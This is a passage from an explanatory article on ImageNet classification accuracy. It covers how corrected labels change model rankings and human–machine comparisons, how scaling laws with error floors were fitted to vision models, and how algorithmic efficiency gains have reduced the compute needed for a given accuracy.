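| InternVL3.5 | Multimodal | 64.3% | 72.6% | 39.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Multimodal | 62.0% | 70.6% | 36.7% |
| PaliGemma 2 | Multimodal | 37.1% | 47.9% | 24.8% |

All the multimodal models gained at least six points from the new labels, while the networks trained on ImageNet gained little or nothing. The ranking is nearly reversed in the last column, except for PaliGemma 2, which ranks last in every column. The choice of images explains some of the reversal, because a model that reproduces the original labels well has to fail where those labels are wrong.

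EVA-02 scored about 90% under both the original and the new labels because its losses and gains nearly cancelled out. It matched the original label on 90.1% of the images but satisfied both sets of labels on only 84.4%. On the other 5.8%, about 1,800 images, it gave an original label that the annotators had rejected. It gained almost as many images under the new rules, which were more generous. The annotators replaced the original label on 2,972 images in all, and EVA-02 repeated the rejected label on about 61% of them. GPT-4o did so on about 38%. The training labels contain similar mistakes, and a network that fits them closely will learn to repeat them.

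The study's scoring limits this conclusion because it counted any answer as correct on the 4.3% of images without a valid label, which helped the weaker models most. Volkov and colleagues excluded such images when they extended the work to the full validation set, and the results were similar. EVA-02 went from 91.33% to 91.38%, and GPT-5.4, a newer multimodal model, went from 72.5% to 77.6%.

The new labels also contain mistakes. About half of the images in the table's last column had a new label that conflicted with a valid answer from GPT-4o. When the annotators rechecked these images, they judged their first correction completely wrong in 50.6% of cases. Some of the labels that EVA-02 was marked wrong for repeating were therefore probably right.

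The answer choices also affect how often a model agrees with the original labels. On a sample of 625 images, GPT-4o chose the original label 99.6% of the time when the alternatives were three random categories, 90.7% when they were easily confused ones, and 74.7% when it had the full list of categories.

### People and machines on corrected labels

Corrected labels also change the comparison with people. Karpathy's 5.1% error rate was measured with five guesses per image, and Shankar and colleagues point out that this can make fine distinctions trivial. ImageNet has five categories of turtle, so a program that recognises a turtle can guess all five without telling them apart.

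Their own comparison allowed one guess per image and accepted any correct answer. To build the labels, three researchers reviewed the 182,597 distinct answers that 72 models had given on 40,683 images. Half of the images came from ImageNet-V2, a later re-creation of the test. The three then stayed away from the data for six months. Two colleagues who had never seen the test images joined them, and all five trained on other pictures. They wrote a 400-page guide to the categories and consulted a dog-show judge with 20 years of experience. Each then labelled 2,000 images over four weeks and could consult 100 example pictures per category, while Karpathy had 13.

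On the 1,000 images from the original validation set, the five people scored between 91.9% and 97.3%. The best model of early 2020 scored 95.5%, significantly below the best person (p = 0.037). On the 590 categories of objects, the people scored 97.0% to 99.1%, and the model scored 95.0%. The people were weaker on animals, as Karpathy had been. All five misclassified the same ten images, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models misclassified the same 27 images, 19 of which show objects, including a cup and a nail. On ImageNet-V2, the people scored about the same as before, while every model lost accuracy.

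Two years later Vasudevan and colleagues corrected the labels further and compared two newer networks with the best of the five people on the same 1,000 images. The networks were ViT-3B, which has three billion weights, and Greedy Soups, which had a top-1 accuracy of 90.9% on the original labels.

| | All categories | Animals and other organisms | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best person | 97.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |
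| ViT-3B | 97.8% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
| Greedy Soups | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.8% |

Greedy Soups leads the best person by 1.2 points, which is 12 photographs, or about two standard errors. On objects, the person leads by roughly one photograph. The comparison may slightly favour the models, because the reviewers had just given them credit for correct answers that nobody had checked before.

The date of human parity depends on how answers are scored. Shankar and colleagues estimate that their five labellers were 3 to 9 points more accurate than the models of early 2015, when the first claims of superhuman accuracy appeared. Scored on one guess against corrected labels, machines caught up with the best person between 2020 and 2022, about when the original score levelled off. That timing is weak evidence that gains flatten after parity, because the best person's score left less than three points for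 any model to gain.

### The mistakes that remain

To find out how many errors were real, Vasudevan and colleagues examined all 676 apparent mistakes that the network ViT-3B made on some 20,000 images with Shankar and colleagues' labels. A panel of five reviewers voted on each answer that no earlier model had given, and discussed every case they disagreed on. In one, they confirmed that a yellow car was a taxi by identifying the city from a bridge in the background and looking up its taxis. In another, the network had answered "bagel" for an unbaked bagel labeled "dough".

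The panel concluded that 298 of the 676 were correct or debatable answers, or cases where the label was wrong. The other 378 were real mistakes. In 64% of these, the network had confused two similar categories, such as two breeds of dog. In another 14%, the object had no ImageNet category and the network had chosen a similar one, for example "hamster" for a chinchilla. In a further 14%, it had named an object that was absent but would have suited the scene, and the rest involved unusual examples of a category. The panel rated 155 mistakes as major, meaning that a person who knew the categories would find them obviously wrong, such as mistaking pieces of dough for a jigsaw puzzle.

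Greedy Soups made 249 real mistakes, of which about 89 were major. On the original labels, its error rate was only 13% lower than ViT-3B's (9.1% against 10.5%), but it made 34% fewer real mistakes and about 43% fewer major ones. The original score still ranked the two models correctly but greatly understated the difference between them.

In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in 962 models. Their program tests six explanations for each error, starting with the mildest. The first three are that the answer and the label are overlapping categories, that the answer names another object in the picture, and that it is a near miss within one of 161 groups of similar categories. If none of the six fits, the error counts as severe. Missing labels alone accounted for up to 60% of a model's errors. The share of severe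 errors fell quickly as accuracy rose, and at equal accuracy it was lower for models trained on more data. Since the program always picks the mildest explanation that fits, it probably undercounts severe errors, but this should affect the trend less than the totals.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, collected the 1,892 validation images that 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet all got wrong, and checked them against Volkov and colleagues' labels. Of those with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label and another 26% showed several objects. Only 11%, or 204 images, showed a single, correctly labelled object. Building new tests from images that models get wrong is likely to select for bad labels in the same way.

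Guo also checked whether the hard images were still hard when their labels were good. Among the images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers missed, 444 showed only the labelled object according to both ReaL and the 2026 labels. Another 36 models, including some trained on billions of images, averaged 44% accuracy on these 444.

Vasudevan and colleagues proposed a test of 68 images on which at least three of four strong models had made a major mistake. A fine-tuned version of *CoCa*, the model that still leads some ImageNet leaderboards, got 42 of them right. Most older networks, as far back as AlexNet, got between 10 and 25. Because the researchers chose images that strong models had gotten wrong, the test understates the gap between strong models and older networks.

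### How much of the plateau the labels explain

The expert panel's results suggest that wrong and missing labels explain most of the remaining apparent errors. Greedy Soups had an error rate of 9.1% on the original labels and 1.4% after the panel's review, so about 85% of its apparent errors disappeared. This comparison is approximate because the reviewed images are a subset of the validation set. However, EVA-02's error rate was 8.6% on the labels of Volkov and colleagues, almost the same as on the original labels.

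Much of this conflict comes from images on which the original and new labels disagree. These make up only 4,150 of the 48,114 images that show at least one ImageNet category, but they account for two thirds of EVA-02's errors under the new labels. EVA-02 was wrong on only about 3% of the other images. The panel was also likely to accept more answers than the annotators, because it saw a model's answer and decided whether it was defensible, whereas the annotators started with the picture and listed what stood out.

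No relabelling is reliable enough to be treated as definitive. In their 2024 survey, Kisel and colleagues found that more than one study had reviewed 57% of the validation images, but that the studies agreed on the labels for only 33%. Guo reports that, for 86% of images, ReaL and the 2026 labels agree on whether the original label is correct. With that much disagreement, a one-point difference between two high-scoring models means little on any one set of labels.

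Wrong and missing labels also help explain why ViT-G's lead over ViT-H nearly vanished on ReaL. ViT-G's error rate there was still about 9%, while similar networks had error rates near 2% after expert review, so many of the errors counted on ReaL were probably faults in its labels. The tiny lead is therefore weak evidence that ViT-G was no better than ViT-H.

Progress is easier to see when the labels are undisputed. On images whose original label the annotators accepted, EVA-02 made about 25% fewer errors than EfficientNet-L2, an older network, compared with only 15% fewer on the original labels. These images may favor models trained on ImageNet, since the original label is always among the accepted answers, but those answers still describe the pictures correctly.

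Label noise does not explain all the remaining errors, because models still misclassify images whose labels nobody disputes. Volkov and colleagues also cropped the images so that each crop contained one labelled object. EVA-02's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 77.8%, though part of that loss comes from unusual framing and from objects that were not the main subject. The newest general-purpose models still trail the specialists on this task. Even on the corrected labels, GPT-5.4 scores almost 14 points below EVA-02.

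The measurement view's prediction was the most accurate on the first question that divides the three views, because much of the remaining error disappeared under expert review. The results also partly support the compounding view, since real mistakes fell faster than the original score indicated, at least among models up to 2023. But ImageNet provides little evidence about whether that continued, because even a perfect model would beat Greedy Soups by only 1.4 points on the expert-reviewed labels.

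## How error falls with more data, compute and larger models

With corrected labels, researchers can see differences between the best ImageNet models that they would miss using the original score. To estimate what a larger model would achieve, they train many models of different sizes, plot each one's error against the resources it used, and fit a formula, called a scaling law, to the points. In the laws fitted to image classifiers, error falls predictably as data, compute and model size grow together, then begins to level off. The level it approaches depends on the training data, the model and the test, so it is not a fixed limit on what machines can learn to recognise.

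### The formula and its four constants

The simplest scaling law is a power law:

*E* = *aC*^(−*b*)

A power law relating error to compute has the form *E* = *aC*^−*b*, where *E* is the error rate, *C* is compute, and *a* and *b* are constants that researchers fit to the measured results. Every tenfold increase in compute divides the error by 10^*b*. If *b* is 0.35, that factor is about 2.2, so an error of 40% falls to 18% after one tenfold increase and to 8% after two. Results that follow a power law lie on a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes.

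The line cannot be right at either end. With enough compute it would bring the error close to zero, even on a test with wrong labels. With very little compute it would give an error above 100%, although a program that always names the same category gets a few images right. Zhai and colleagues therefore added a constant for each end:

*E* = *a*(*C* + *d*)^(−*b*) + *c*

The constant *c* is the error floor. As compute grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the error approaches *c*, which bends the curve at the high end. The constant *d* bends it at the low end by stopping the error from rising without limit as compute nears zero. Once *C* is much larger than *d*, adding *d* makes almost no difference. The reducible error, the part above the floor, is roughly *a* after one unit of compute, and *b* determines how fast it falls from there.

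The floor is the error predicted for similar networks trained on similar data with unlimited compute, and nobody has trained such models. It could come from wrong labels, gaps in the training data or a weakness of the training method, but the formula does not show which.

### Up to two billion weights and three billion images

Zhai and colleagues trained Vision Transformers, a type of network that divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. The networks had from 5 million to nearly 2 billion weights and were trained on 1 million to 3 billion images. Training runs used from less than one core-day to more than 10,000 core-days of compute, where a core-day is one core of Google's TPUv3 chip running for a day.

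They tested each network on ImageNet in two ways. In one they fine-tuned the whole network on the full training set. In the other, called 10-shot, they left the network unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top of it, using ten labelled images per category. They then fitted the formula to the best results at each level of compute. Zhai and colleagues give these constants:

- **Fine-tuned:** *E* = 0.26(*C* + 0.01)^(−0.35) + 0.09
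- **10-shot:** *E* = 0.63(*C* + 0.52)^(−0.32) + 0.12

The table shows the errors that these formulas produce. The last row lies well beyond most of the training runs.

| Compute (core-days) | Fine-tuned error | 10-shot error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.9% | 67.1% |
| 10 | 20.6% | 41.7% |
| 100 | 14.2% | 26.4% |
| 1,000 | 11.3% | 18.9% |
| 10,000 | 10.0% | 15.3% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 13.6% |

The measured results followed a straight line on the logarithmic chart as compute grew more than a hundredfold, but the largest models did worse than that trend. In the fine-tuned column, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 55% of the reducible error. The gain shrinks from 14.3 percentage points to 0.5 because each increase leaves less reducible error to remove.

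Halving the reducible error takes about seven times the compute. The 500-fold increase that Thompson and colleagues estimated isn't directly comparable, because it is for halving the whole error. Under this formula, a fine-tuned model with 10% error could never halve its whole error, because nine of those ten percentage points are irreducible.

Accuracy also levels off within single training runs. A network with one billion weights reached 81.3% accuracy on the 10-shot test after processing 1.6 billion images, counting repeats. It reached 83.9% after 8.2 billion and 84.5% after 26 billion. A network with nearly two billion weights reached 84.9% after about 20 billion, so the larger network scored slightly higher after processing fewer images.

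Larger networks also learned more from each image. A network with about 5 million weights needed nearly 100 times as many images as one with 300 million to reach the same 10-shot error, and about 20 times as many when both were fine-tuned. On the set of 30 million images, the larger network stopped improving and then got worse with extra training. Its 10-shot accuracy peaked at 72.2% after about 55 passes through the set and had dropped to 67.2% after ten times as much training.

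The formula has limits even within this study. At zero compute, the published constants give a fine-tuned error of 139%, which is impossible, so the curve is only meaningful for networks of roughly the sizes the team trained. The same kind of curve did not fit well on a test of recognising cat and dog breeds. Zhai and colleagues suggested that their models might not be ideal or that the law might not be universal, and warned that the law might fail at larger scales or for other types of network.

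### Whether the floor belongs to the test

Zhai and colleagues took the bend at the high end as support for "fundamental performance ceilings for ImageNet", partly because their largest network had improved so little on the ReaL labels. The best fine-tuned models since then have mostly stayed near the predicted floor, with errors of about 9%. Only *OmniVec*'s doubtful 7.6% is clearly below it. Expert reviewers blamed the labels for most of the remaining apparent errors of one of these fine-tuned models, so flaws in the test probably account for much of the floor.

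But the same paper has evidence that floors also depend on training. When the team repeated the 10-shot experiment with up to 13 million images from ImageNet-21k, a public collection, the fitted floor was 24% instead of 12%. The test images and labels were the same, so faults in the test cannot explain the difference. The networks in the repeat were smaller, though, so the change of data may not explain all of it.

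The choice of images mattered even when the amount of training stayed the same. Networks trained on Zhai and colleagues' three billion images scored about one percentage point higher on ImageNet than networks trained on an older set of 300 million, whether the network was small or large. The advantage appeared before the networks had gone through the older set once, so it did not come only from avoiding repeated images.

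*Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training* (Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues, 2021) examined error floors across a much wider range of tasks. It used results from more than 4,800 training runs that Google researchers had made for other purposes, with networks of 10 million to 10 billion weights. Each network had first learned to sort either 303 million private images or the 14 million in ImageNet-21k. The paper compared accuracy on this pre-training task with accuracy on more than 20 other tasks, such as naming car models or classifying land use in aerial photographs.

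Accuracy on the other tasks rose with pre-training accuracy but usually levelled off well below 100%. The team described the relationship with a formula similar to a scaling law:

*e*(task) = *k* · *e*(pre-training)^*α* + *e*(floor)

The floor is the error that would remain on a task if the network made no mistakes in pre-training. For some tasks, including classifying tissue samples from bowel cancer, accuracy stopped rising within the range of models studied. In controlled experiments, enlarging the network, adding images and training for longer all moved the results along the same curve, so none of the three could bring the error below the floor.

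One possible explanation is that some images are inherently ambiguous, so no classifier could name them all correctly. Abnar and colleagues rejected this as the whole explanation because the floor for the same task changed with the pre-training data and the number of labelled examples, while ambiguity in the test images would stay the same. Ambiguity could still contribute. The floors were lower when networks received more labelled examples, so part of each floor also reflects a shortage of examples for the task. This shortage is less of a problem when a network is fine-tuned on all of ImageNet.

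They also tested the output of different layers and found a likely reason for the early levelling off. For the tissue samples, a classifier that used the output of the fifth or sixth layer did better than one that used the last. The later layers had apparently specialised in distinctions that were useful for web photographs but not for tissue under a microscope. On ImageNet, which resembles the pre-training images, the last layers worked best.

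One measure can also improve steadily even when another has a floor. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained networks to generate small images by predicting one colour value at a time. The networks' score, called the loss, is high when they give a low probability to the value that comes next. Even a perfect model would have some loss, because nobody can predict every detail of a photograph from the part already seen. For images of 32 by 32 pixels, the team's fit gives a floor of 2.20.

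By the same fit, increasing a network from 10 million to 100 million weights lowers its loss only from about 2.41 to 2.36. Henighan and colleagues then fine-tuned the networks to classify ImageNet pictures shrunk to the same size. As the networks grew, classification error kept falling along a straight line on the logarithmic chart, with no clear floor, well past the size at which the generative loss had begun to flatten. They concluded that the last small reductions in loss contained much of the information about what the pictures showed.

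The experiment shows that a flattening curve is poor evidence that a model has stopped learning anything useful, but it doesn't show that ImageNet accuracy can rise indefinitely. The networks were classifying tiny, blurred pictures, which is much harder than the standard test, so their error rates may have been too high to reveal a floor, if one exists.

### One hundred billion image-text pairs

*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) reports the largest published experiment on training data for vision. The experiment separates the amount of training from the number of different images, which usually grow together. The researchers collected 100 billion images from the web with their accompanying text, ten times more than the largest set reported before. They removed harmful images and personal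 information but did not filter by quality or language. They then drew random subsets of 10 billion and 1 billion image-text pairs.

They trained networks of three sizes on each set to match images with their texts. The largest network had about 600 million weights. Every network processed up to 100 billion examples in total, which meant one pass through the full collection or 100 passes through the smallest subset. The comparison therefore holds compute constant and changes only the variety of the data.

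A network of this kind can classify images zero-shot by checking which category name best matches the picture. The team tested this on ImageNet. They also tested whether the networks could identify which country a photograph came from, given ten labelled examples per country. Those photographs came from Dollar Street, a collection of pictures of household objects from homes around the world. The table gives the results for the largest network.

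| | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ImageNet, zero-shot:** measured error | 29.6% | 25.6% | 24.9% |
| Fitted floor | 26.7% | 24.5% | 23.3% |
| Fitted exponent | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| **Dollar Street, country:** measured error | 64.6% | 59.1% | 53.7% |
| Fitted floor | 61.0% | 56.4% | 52.5% |
| Fitted exponent | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.64 |

Increasing the data from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs reduced error by 0.7 points on ImageNet (a 3% relative reduction) and by 5.4 points on Dollar Street (9%). The difference between the two datasets was not statistically significant (p = 0.9) across all the traditional tests, which the paper calls Western-centric, but was significant (p = 0.002) across the tests of cultural diversity.

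To use the fitted constants to compare more varied data with more training on the same data, we need to know what the formula's variable *x* stands for. It must be the number of examples processed, including repeats, although the paper's introduction calls it data size. The team fitted a separate curve for each network and dataset, using nine measurements taken after the network had processed between 3 and 100 billion examples, so the set of images stays the same within each curve.

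Take the largest network and the full collection. Its ImageNet error is 24.9% and the floor is 23.3%, so the reducible error is 1.6 points. Ten times more training would mean going through the same 100 billion pairs ten times. With an exponent of 0.52, that leaves

1.6 × 10^(−0.52) ≈ 0.5 points

above the floor. The error would be about 23.8%, an improvement of 1.1 points. Unlimited training on the same collection would gain only half a point more.

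By the same calculation, ten times more training on the 10-billion-pair subset would lower the ImageNet error by about 0.8 points. Switching to the more varied data lowered it by nearly as much, 0.7 points, with no extra compute. On Dollar Street, ten times more training would lower the error by about 2 points, whereas the more varied data lowered it by 5.4.

The floors fell as the data became more varied. On ImageNet, the floor for the largest network dropped from 26.7% to 24.5% and then to 23.3%, and the floors for the two smaller networks also fell at both steps. Some measured errors were below the floors fitted to less varied data. With 100 billion pairs, for example, the largest network's error on Dollar Street was 53.7%, although the curve for 10 billion pairs implied that no amount of training could bring it below 56.4%. The floor for 10 billion pairs was therefore a limit of that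 dataset rather than of the task.

Rare material seems to account for much of the difference. ImageNet's categories are mostly common things, and 10 billion web pages already contain plenty of them. Only 0.113% of the collection comes from pages in Bengali, which is about 11 million pairs in the middle-sized subset and 113 million in the full collection. With the full collection, the largest network's error in picking the right Bengali caption for a picture fell from 61.2% to 56.7%. In German, a much more common language online, it fell only from 22.8% to 21.9%.

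Wang and colleagues tested whether some gains were larger simply because high error rates leave more room to improve. On the captions, which cover 36 languages with very different error rates, they found only a weak correlation between a network's starting performance and its gain. More varied data did not always help, however. With it, the largest network's zero-shot error on CIFAR-100, a standard test with small pictures, rose from 19.8% to 21.4%. It also brought no consistent benefit when the team built multimodal models on top of medium-sized networks from the experiment.

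*CoCa* reached a zero-shot error of 13.7% on ImageNet in 2022, so neither 24.9% nor the floor of 23.3% is close to the limit. Wang and colleagues explain that their networks learned from many languages, skipped half of each image to save compute, and used almost unfiltered data. When they used another model to select 5 billion English pairs with matching text and images, a medium-sized network did better on the traditional tests and worse on those of cultural diversity. Network size mattered even more. With the full collection, the fitted ImageNet floor was 37.9% for the smallest network, 27.1% for the middle one and 23.3% for the largest.

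These results give each of the three views some support. Error keeps falling when data, compute and models all grow, as the compounding view predicts, and a floor fitted to one dataset does not mean that progress ends there. But on ImageNet, ten times more unique data improved results by less than one point, a small gain of the kind the flattening view predicts. The measurement view best explains the 9% floor for fine-tuned models, but label faults cannot explain why zero-shot floors on the same images vary so widely.

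### How far to trust a fitted curve

Estimating a floor is difficult because several combinations of constants can fit the same results. Over the range that researchers measured, a curve that falls quickly towards a high floor may look almost the same as one that falls slowly towards a low floor, and the two separate only beyond that range.

The curve that best fits early results may not best predict later ones. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai, 2022) showed this with a Vision Transformer, fitting curves to its 10-shot ImageNet error up to 500 million examples and checking them against its error between 1 and 2 billion. Exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 fitted the early results almost equally well. The best fit was 0.24, but 0.40 gave the best predictions. Ten times more training removes 42% of the reducible error if the exponent is 0.24,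 and 60% if it is 0.40.

They recommended judging a scaling law by how well it predicts results left out of the fit. They also proposed a more flexible formula, which gave the most accurate predictions in over 70% of their 72 image classification tasks. Wang and colleagues used this method for the 100-billion-pair study. Near the floor, the flexible formula behaves almost exactly like the simple power law, so the calculations above are a close approximation.

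The same ambiguity weakens one of that study's results. As the data grew from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs, the largest network's error floor on ImageNet fell from 24.5% to 23.3%, but its exponent also fell, from 0.64 to 0.52. An uncertain fit could produce a lower floor and a smaller exponent together by chance. Across the traditional tests, the differences in fitted constants were not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The Dollar Street result is more secure, because the exponent rose while the floor fell, and the measured error went below the old floor.

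Other fits in the study are unreliable. Each curve fits four constants to only nine measurements. On one test of assigning photographs to regions, the fitted exponent is 0.00, which would mean that more training never helps, yet the fitted floor is 4.5 points below the measured error. On a test of recognizing car models, the fitted floor for the largest network rises from 9.1% to 10.1% with ten times more data, then falls to 8.3%.

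The choice of models can also mislead. Abnar and colleagues point out that researchers tune the training settings of their largest models most carefully, because those models set the records. This makes smaller models look worse than they need to, so scaling up looks more beneficial than it is.

Even trends that fit very well cannot all continue indefinitely. Henighan and colleagues fitted one curve to loss against compute and another to loss against the amount of data. Extended far enough, the compute curve predicts a lower loss than the data curve does for the number of images that such a training run would process. At least one trend must therefore break down before that point, but the team could not tell which.

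Advice drawn from scaling laws has changed. Henighan and colleagues concluded from their fits that most additional compute should go into larger networks, with data growing much more slowly. Two years later, according to Wang and colleagues, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that smaller language models trained on much more data could match larger ones for the same compute.

A group outside Google has since tested the formula of Zhai and colleagues on larger training runs. In *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of training on images and text. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and MaMMUT also learns to write captions. The team used 15 network designs and 11 amounts of training, from 1.28 million to about 3 billion examples. On all three public datasets they tried, CLIP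 was more accurate at small scales and MaMMUT at large ones, so a comparison at a single small scale would have favoured the method that was less accurate at large scales.

The team then used the curves to predict ImageNet accuracy for networks trained on 12.8 billion examples, four times as many as in any run used for the fit. For CLIP, they predicted 79.6%, with a 95% range of 78.8% to 80.4%. The prediction was accurate, but the result was available before they made it, because an earlier project had already trained such a network and measured 79.2%.

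The prediction for MaMMUT was less accurate. The curve gave 82.0%, with a range of 81.5% to 82.6%, but Nezhurina and colleagues trained and released a network of that size that scored 80.3%. The gap may be due to repetition, because the predictions assumed mostly new examples, while both networks went through a set of 1.4 billion pairs about nine times. The stated ranges do not account for such differences. They include only the uncertainty in the fitted constants and assume that the formula still applies. An estimate of an error floor needs an even wider range, because it describes unlimited training, while these predictions extrapolated only four times beyond the data.

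## How better algorithms lower the cost of a given accuracy

Each scaling law describes one way of training a network, but researchers keep finding better ways that reach the same accuracy with less compute. Whether gains can remain affordable depends on how these savings compare with the extra compute needed for each further reduction in error. On ImageNet the savings have been large, but at the pace measured up to 2022, halving the error through these savings alone would take more than ten years.

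### Why each further gain costs more

The strongest cost argument for the flattening view comes from Thompson and colleagues. In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, they first work out how steeply compute has to rise in theory:

1. Deep networks usually have more weights than training examples, so researchers who add data must also enlarge the network.
2. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of examples. If both double, compute quadruples.
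3. In standard statistical theory, the typical error of a prediction shrinks at best with the square root of the number of examples. Halving the error therefore takes four times the data.
4. Four times the data and four times the weights take 16 times the compute.

Compute therefore grows at least as the fourth power of performance, defined as one divided by the error. The theory concerns numerical predictions, so it is only a rough guide to a test that counts wrong labels. It also assumes that a network has at least as many weights as training examples, which is no longer true of every network. ViT-G, for example, learned from more images than it has weights. The calculation still works as long as weights and data grow in proportion.

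Compute has risen much faster than this minimum. The team gathered 1,058 papers on five tasks and fitted a straight line to error and compute on logarithmic scales. For ImageNet the exponent was 9 rather than the minimum of 4, so halving the error takes about 500 times as much compute (2⁹ = 512). In 2022 Thompson and colleagues revised the study with more papers. Both versions measured compute in two ways, by counting arithmetic operations and by multiplying the chips' speed by their running time.

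| | First version, 2020 | Revision, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent from operations (95% range) | 9 (7 to 13.9) | 12.1 (10.6 to 14.1) |
| Exponent from chips and running time | about 14 | 10.8 |
| Lowest error at the time, and its projected cost | 11.5%, $1 million | 9.0%, $1 million |
| Projected cost of 5% error | $100 billion | $1 billion |
| Projected cost of 1% error | $10²⁰ | $10¹⁶ |

The costs are rounded to powers of ten, and the largest is about a million times the world's annual economic output. The costs appear to be based on the exponent from chips and running time. In the first version, cutting the error from 11.5% to 5% takes 100,000 times the compute, which matches (11.5/5)¹⁴. An exponent of 9 would require only about 1,800 times the compute. A differently shaped curve fitted the 2020 data about equally well and put the cost of 5% error at $10¹⁹. Thompson and colleagues offered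 the projections as a measure of how much more efficient the methods would have to become, and did not expect anyone to spend such sums.

The methods became more efficient. *CoCa* reached 9% error in 2022, which on the first version's curve should have taken about 30 times the compute of an 11.5% model. On the revised curve, 9% error requires roughly 10²³ operations and $1 million, the same as the first version's estimate for 11.5%. This comparison is rough because the figures are rounded and the two versions use different prices and sets of models. No model has reached 5% error, and even *OmniVec*'s doubtful score corresponds to an error of 7.6%.

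That doesn't show that cost was the obstacle, because about 9% may be the lowest error that the original labels allow. If we fit a power law without a floor, any slowdown near the floor looks like a rise in the cost of accuracy. We can estimate this effect from the curve Zhai and colleagues fitted to their fine-tuned networks. Near 14% error, that curve has the same slope as a power law with an exponent of 8. Near 11.5%, the matching exponent is 13, and it grows without limit as the error approaches 9%. Faults in the test labels could therefore account for much of the steepness that Thompson and colleagues measured.

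Thompson and colleagues also considered why their exponents are higher than those from experiments within one family of networks. For NASNet, a family from 2017, the exponent is 5.3. If that trend continued to the compute of one of the largest vision models, the error would be 6.85%, more than two percentage points lower than that of any model of the time. No NASNet has done this well. The researchers suspect that such trends look steep because the family's small networks perform poorly, not because its large ones are unusually good.

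Their 2022 study also measured the effect of better algorithms, by adding the year of publication to the fit. Three years of algorithmic progress reduced error as much as a tenfold increase in compute, so algorithms alone doubled effective compute about every 11 months. But with compute held constant, a year of progress removed only about 5% of the errors, for example lowering the error rate from 9% to 8.6%. At that rate, halving the error would take about 14 years. If compute also grew tenfold each year, as it did for the largest deep learning systems between 2012 and 2019, halving the error would take about three and a half years.

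That growth was expensive, because much of it came from using more machines for longer. AlexNet trained on two graphics processors for five or six days in 2012. In 2020, one of the leading ImageNet models used 2,048 cores of Google's TPU chips for 11 days.

### Matching AlexNet with less compute

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, trained popular networks from scratch and counted the operations each needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy, 79.1% with five guesses per image. Between 2012 and 2019, the number of operations needed fell 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Over the same period, Moore's law, the trend of doubling the number of components on a chip every two years, would have made hardware about 11 times more efficient.

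EfficientNet-b0, the most efficient network of 2019, needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images than AlexNet and half as many operations per pass. GoogLeNet needed 11 times fewer passes than AlexNet but over twice as many operations per pass, so it used 4.3 times less computation overall. Hernandez and Brown attribute these reductions to several improvements, including layers with fewer connections, the shortcut connections that ResNet introduced, and automated searches for better designs.

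The exact figure depends on choices that have little to do with the algorithms. AlexNet came within 0.3 points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its designers had stopped there, the saving would have been 30-fold. Changing how quickly the newer networks' learning steps shrank during training often raised their measured efficiency by a factor of two to four, without meaningfully affecting final accuracy. The figure also counts only the final training run, not the computation used to find the design, which can be large when a program searches through many candidates.

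Hernandez and Brown thought 44-fold was probably an underestimate. The figure covers progress only from AlexNet onward, so it leaves out the largest reduction in compute, which made AlexNet's accuracy feasible in the first place. Later networks had also been tuned for higher accuracy rather than for reaching AlexNet's level quickly.

"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" estimates the growth in effective compute, which combines increases in compute with gains in efficiency. The largest AI training runs used about 300,000 times more compute in 2018 than in 2012, and image classification networks had become about 25 times more efficient to train by then. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold increase. The paper acknowledges that this calculation is speculative, because it applies a saving measured on image classification to systems that played games or processed language.

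For the flattening view, the main weakness of this evidence is that AlexNet's accuracy is far below that of the best models. Thompson and colleagues suggested in 2020 that better algorithms might reduce the compute needed for old results without improving the best results as much. Hernandez and Brown ran a smaller check at the accuracy of ResNet-50, a 50-layer version of the 2015 contest winner. The compute needed to reach that accuracy fell tenfold in about four years, halving every 17 months, which is nearly the same pace as at AlexNet's clearly lower accuracy. But ResNet-50 was also well behind the best models by 2019.

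### Dividing the credit between algorithms, compute and data

To include models at every level, Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a formula to published ImageNet results. It predicts top-1 accuracy from a model's training compute, the number of training images and the year:

accuracy = σ(*C*) × σ(*D*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*))

*C* = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

*D* = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(images)

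The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Compute and images are both multiples of what AlexNet used, so for AlexNet itself the logarithms are zero. *C* is then 0.889 and *D* is 1.783, and the predicted accuracy is 0.709 × 0.856, or about 61%. AlexNet's actual score was about 63%. (The full version also includes random variation around the prediction.)

The year stands for better algorithms. Doubling compute adds 0.154 × ln 2, or 0.107, to *C*, while each passing year adds 0.159. Algorithms therefore match a doubling of compute in

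0.107 / 0.159 ≈ 0.67 years, or about eight months

Erdil and Besiroglu report nine months instead because they refitted the formula to many random resamples of their data and averaged the results. A few resamples gave very long doubling times, which pulled the average up. The 95% range runs from about 4 to 25 months. Over ten years, better algorithms would multiply effective compute by about 28 if the doubling time were 25 months, and by more than a billion if it were 4 months.

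The estimate is close to the 11 months implied by Thompson and colleagues' 2022 fit. But Erdil and Besiroglu built on the dataset from the first version of that study, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than independent data would provide. They also assumed a constant rate of improvement because they had too few models to estimate a separate rate for each year. Their result therefore can't show whether algorithmic progress slowed after models reached human parity.

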